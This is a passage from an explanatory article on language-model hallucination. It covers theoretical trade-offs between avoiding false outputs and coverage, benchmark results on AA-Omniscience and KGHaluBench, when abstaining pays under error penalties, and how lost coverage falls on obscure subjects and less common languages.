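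Kalavasis and colleagues also considered two weaker goals. One allows any finite number of omissions but no errors. The other allows both, as long as the learner's output stays closer to the target than to any other candidate. Neither is possible for these lists if the learner must also be stable, meaning it eventually stops changing the set of strings it can write. The learner in the example meets the first goal only because the number it leaves out keeps changing.

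If the learner also sees strings labelled as false, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable list. In the example, it could keep every number until one was labelled false. Kalavasis and colleagues see this result as support for training on human feedback after pretraining.

### Allowing some errors

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the learner make errors forever but limit how often. Their hallucination rate is the long-run share of steps on which the learner writes something false, which differs from the ratio in AA-Omniscience. They measure breadth by listing the target's strings in a fixed order and taking the long-run share that the learner eventually writes. The best breadth anyone can guarantee is one half, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the examples, which can make up the other half.

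By this measure, countable lists require no trade-off. Kleinberg and Wei had already found an algorithm that reaches a breadth of one half for every such list and stops making errors after a finite time. Errors are unavoidable only for some uncountable collections.

In one of these, the strings are arranged on a tree that splits in two at every node. The first node holds one string, nodes on the next level hold two each, then three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path. Once the learner has seen one string from a node, it can safely write the others. But when it has seen them all, it has to guess which branch comes next, and the examples can be ordered so that it always guesses wrong. The errors then never stop, but their rate falls towards zero. There are at most 100 in the first 5,050 steps (2%) and at most 1,000 in the first 500,500 (0.2%).

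Panigrahi and colleagues then prove that for every hallucination rate above zero and every breadth up to one half, some collection allows exactly that combination and nothing better. On such a collection, a learner can't lower its hallucination rate even by giving up all breadth, and it can't gain breadth by hallucinating more. They leave open whether hallucinating more can increase breadth on other collections. Kalavasis and colleagues similarly leave open how much of the target a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate. The theory therefore doesn't yet establish how much coverage must be lost for a given reduction in false answers.

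These results support a fairly modest claim about chatbots. A model trained only on true text can't learn from it exactly which other statements are true, so some of what it could say will be false unless it also leaves out some true statements. Kalavasis and colleagues say that most of their theorems extend to models that respond to prompts. But breadth requires only that a model give every true statement a nonzero probability, while a user needs the right answer to come first. The theorems also assume that the set of true statements is infinite, because the training examples would eventually include every member of a finite set. The birthdays of everyone now alive, for example, are a finite list that a database could hold in full.

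The learner also has to write something at every step. If it could decline whenever it reached a fork in the tree, it would make no errors, and it would decline at most 100 times in the first 5,050 steps. For question answering, then, the loss of coverage from declining has to be measured.

### Three leaders on one benchmark

In early September 2026, a different model led on each main measure of AA-Omniscience, the closed-book benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only 1 billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, compared with 12% for the next lowest.

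The other figures can be derived from these, ignoring rounding. Fable's net score implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 73%. Astra's accuracy was not among the three highest, so it answered at most 65% right and at most 21% wrong. Astra scored higher because it made fewer errors, although it gave fewer correct answers.

MiniCPM5-1B comes from OpenBMB, a Chinese laboratory that Tsinghua University's language group helped found. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it declined the vast majority of the questions and had a net score of −1. Its hallucination rate rounds to 1%, so it answered at most 1.5% of the questions wrongly. Because its net score was negative, it gave even fewer correct answers, at most about 1%, or 60 of the 6,000 questions. A program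 that replied "I don't know" to every question would have had a slightly better net score and a hallucination rate of zero.

One user asked on OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page whether the result was a mistake, since the model appeared to be an almost ideal source of knowledge. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get a low rate by refusing often, and that readers should consider the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered. It had left the result out of its own list of benchmarks for this reason.

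The model's caution still has some value. Other models with fewer than 2 billion weights typically had net scores between −70 and −89, so they answered at least about 70% of the questions wrongly. A user of MiniCPM5-1B would learn almost nothing from its answers to these questions, but would rarely be misled.

Scores on version 1.1, the October edition from Artificial Analysis, can't be compared with those above. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led this edition with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with a net score of 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable still had the highest accuracy, 68%. If Carbon gave few partially correct answers, its scores imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, compared with 68% and 22% for Fable.

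Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the new edition, 4%. It was not among the top three for net score, so its accuracy can't have been much above 49%. That combination is far more useful than MiniCPM5-1B's, although the two models' hallucination rates look similar. Later in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon.

Figures that developers publish about their own models need extra care. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Over a few hours, the hallucination rate listed for Astra fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra's rate was lower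 than Sol's in both versions, but it went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

### Equal knowledge and unequal errors

Differences in abstention are easiest to see between models that know about the same amount. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) found such a pair in *KGHaluBench*. Their benchmark picks subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. One question asks for Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Software first labels each response as an abstention, as "aligned" if it matches a description of the subject, or as a hallucination if it doesn't. It then checks the three details in the aligned responses.

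| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% |

The percentages are shares of all responses. If we treat the aligned responses as correct, Jackson and colleagues' formula gives hallucination rates of 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma. Both models gave aligned responses for the same share of subjects, but Llama abstained on about half of the rest, while Gemma gave false descriptions of nearly all of them.

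"Aligned" is a lenient standard, because both models got about half of the details wrong even in these responses. Still, per 100 questions, or 300 details, Llama gave almost 29 fewer false descriptions than Gemma and nearly as many correct details, about 55 compared with 56. The sorting agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time, but the gap between the models is large.

This is good evidence that fewer false answers need not mean much less coverage. It doesn't show that a developer could make Gemma perform like Llama with so little loss of coverage, because the two models differ in much more than their tendency to abstain.

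### When losing correct answers pays

Suppose a change to a model loses *c* correct answers and avoids *w* wrong ones. If each error costs *L* points, the change loses *c* points and gains *wL*. It therefore pays when

*L* > *c*/*w*

A change that loses 60 correct answers and avoids 40 wrong ones improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, exceeds 1.5 points. When all of these answers become abstentions, this condition matches the confidence threshold, since 60% of the withheld answers were right and the threshold for *L* = 1.5 is also 60%. Pruning is less predictable, because it can turn correct answers into wrong ones. If wrong answers increase and correct ones decrease, the change lowers the score whatever the penalty.

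The next table applies the rule to a hypothetical model that answers 1,000 questions. The developer can either prune the model or leave it intact and withhold its least confident answers.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 550 | 350 | 100 | 200 | −500 |
| Pruned | 430 | 270 | 300 | 160 | −380 |
| Original, withholding doubtful answers | 500 | 200 | 300 | 300 | −100 |

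Pruning loses 120 correct answers and avoids 80 wrong ones, so *c*/*w* is 1.5. It lowers the score at *L* = 1 and raises it at *L* = 3. Withholding answers loses 50 correct ones and avoids 150 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.33, so it scores higher than pruning at both penalties. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would miss this and recommend pruning wherever errors carry a high penalty. At *L* = 3, a model that never answered would score higher than all three versions.

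The rule also works for choosing between two existing models. Each row of the table below compares a more cautious model with one that answers more often, on a single edition of AA-Omniscience. *c* and *w* are percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores. The scores for the first pair come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for the third from a September report by Artificial Analysis (2026).

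| More cautious model | Other model | *c* | *w* | Cautious model is better when *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 7 | about 1.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 17 | about 0.5 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5 9B | 8 | 49 | about 0.2 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | Qwen3.5 0.8B | at most 6 | at least 87 | less than 0.1 |

Which model in the first pair scores higher depends on the penalty. At *L* = 1, Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 13 to 10, but at *L* = 3 it scores about −67 and Claude Opus 4.5 about −56. In the other rows, the cautious model scores higher even at fairly low penalties. In the last row, answering more questions gained Qwen3.5 0.8B little, since it can have got at most about 6% of the questions right.

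A model can also decline too many questions. Robertson and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini declined 49.67% of their questions, while GPT-5 declined 10.07%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-mini gave about 88 fewer correct details than GPT-5. If we assume that every detail in a hallucinated response is false, it also gave about 31 fewer false ones. If a correct detail earns one point, GPT-5-mini would therefore be the better choice only when a false detail loses more than about 2.9 points. This figure is rough because the checker counts missing details as wrong, and the smaller model probably also stores less knowledge. Robertson and colleagues suggest that a model that declines should tell the user where to find reliable information, which would reduce the harm from each lost answer.

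### Small models that look things up

If a system can search, its model may not need to hold many facts. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* page describes a model with 2.5 billion weights, intended for local assistants and work with tools. According to Artificial Analysis, the model attempted only 29% of the questions on AA-Omniscience and got 8% of all questions right. However, it scored 59% on a test of reasoning over long documents, one point behind Ling 3.0 Tiny. A model that recalls very few facts can therefore still use many of those it is given. Pruned models similarly lose recall before they lose the ability to read.

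One advantage of this arrangement is that a small model costs less to run. Its readiness to abstain also becomes more useful, because software can respond to "I don't know" by starting a search, whereas a confident false answer would not trigger one. But reading has limits too. On a harder test with professional documents, MiniCPM5-2B completed only 1% of the tasks, and the much larger gpt-oss-20b completed 2%.

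The best argument for a broad memory is that a model needs it to choose what to search for. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a user asks about "MCP" in a context where it clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. A model that has never learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. It could then read the results accurately and give a well-sourced answer to the wrong question.

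A system that searches for the right thing 95% of the time and answers 95% of those questions correctly gets about 90% right overall. If it searches for the right thing only 70% of the time, it gets at most 70% right through search, however carefully it reads the results.

Robertson and colleagues' results suggest that small models are weak in this respect. When they did not abstain, models with 8 to 32 billion weights failed to describe the right subject 54.75% of the time, compared with 11.91% for the larger commercial models. The gap in knowledge of details was smaller. This weakness matters more for abbreviations, nicknames and descriptions, which a model has to interpret before it can search, than for names of people or places, which the system can search for directly.

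A broad memory also helps when search is of little use. The only source for a fact about a village may be a book that was in the training data but isn't on the open web. A phone without a connection can't search at all, which is a problem for small models because one of their main attractions is that they can run on a user's own device. A database on the device would help, but only with questions that match its entries.

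The case for small models is therefore strongest for a company that answers questions from its own documents, where the subject is known and the text is available. A general assistant could perhaps look up birthdays and founding dates in a database, but it has to recognise a very wide range of names and terms. Size alone doesn't make it reliable, though. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models tended to be more accurate, yet Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

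### Whose questions lose coverage first

When a model loses coverage, it tends to lose it on subjects that its training text seldom mentions. Robertson and colleagues estimate how well known a subject is from measures such as page views, links and the length of its Wikipedia article. The kind of subject and the kind of detail also matter. Robertson and colleagues point out that writers describe fictional characters at length but often mention paintings only briefly, and that an album's artist is usually better known than its record label.

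People who ask about small places, minor artists or local history are therefore likely to lose answers before people who ask about capital cities. People who write in less common languages are also likely to lose answers sooner. For example, pruning damaged Qwen3-8B far more in Swahili than in English.

Benchmarks may understate these losses. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata under-represents marginalised topics and subjects from outside the English-speaking world, so a test drawn from Wikidata will rarely cover them. AA-Omniscience concentrates on subjects with economic value.

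An average can also hide a loss that a benchmark does measure. Suppose a change to a model has these effects:

| Subjects | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | *c*/*w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 10 | 60 | 0.17 |
| Obscure | 40 | 20 | 2.00 |
| All | 50 | 80 | 0.63 |

At *L* = 1, the change gains 30 points overall, because questions about well-known subjects gain 50 points and questions about obscure ones lose 20. A developer who saw only the bottom row would approve the change, and people who ask about obscure subjects would get a worse model.
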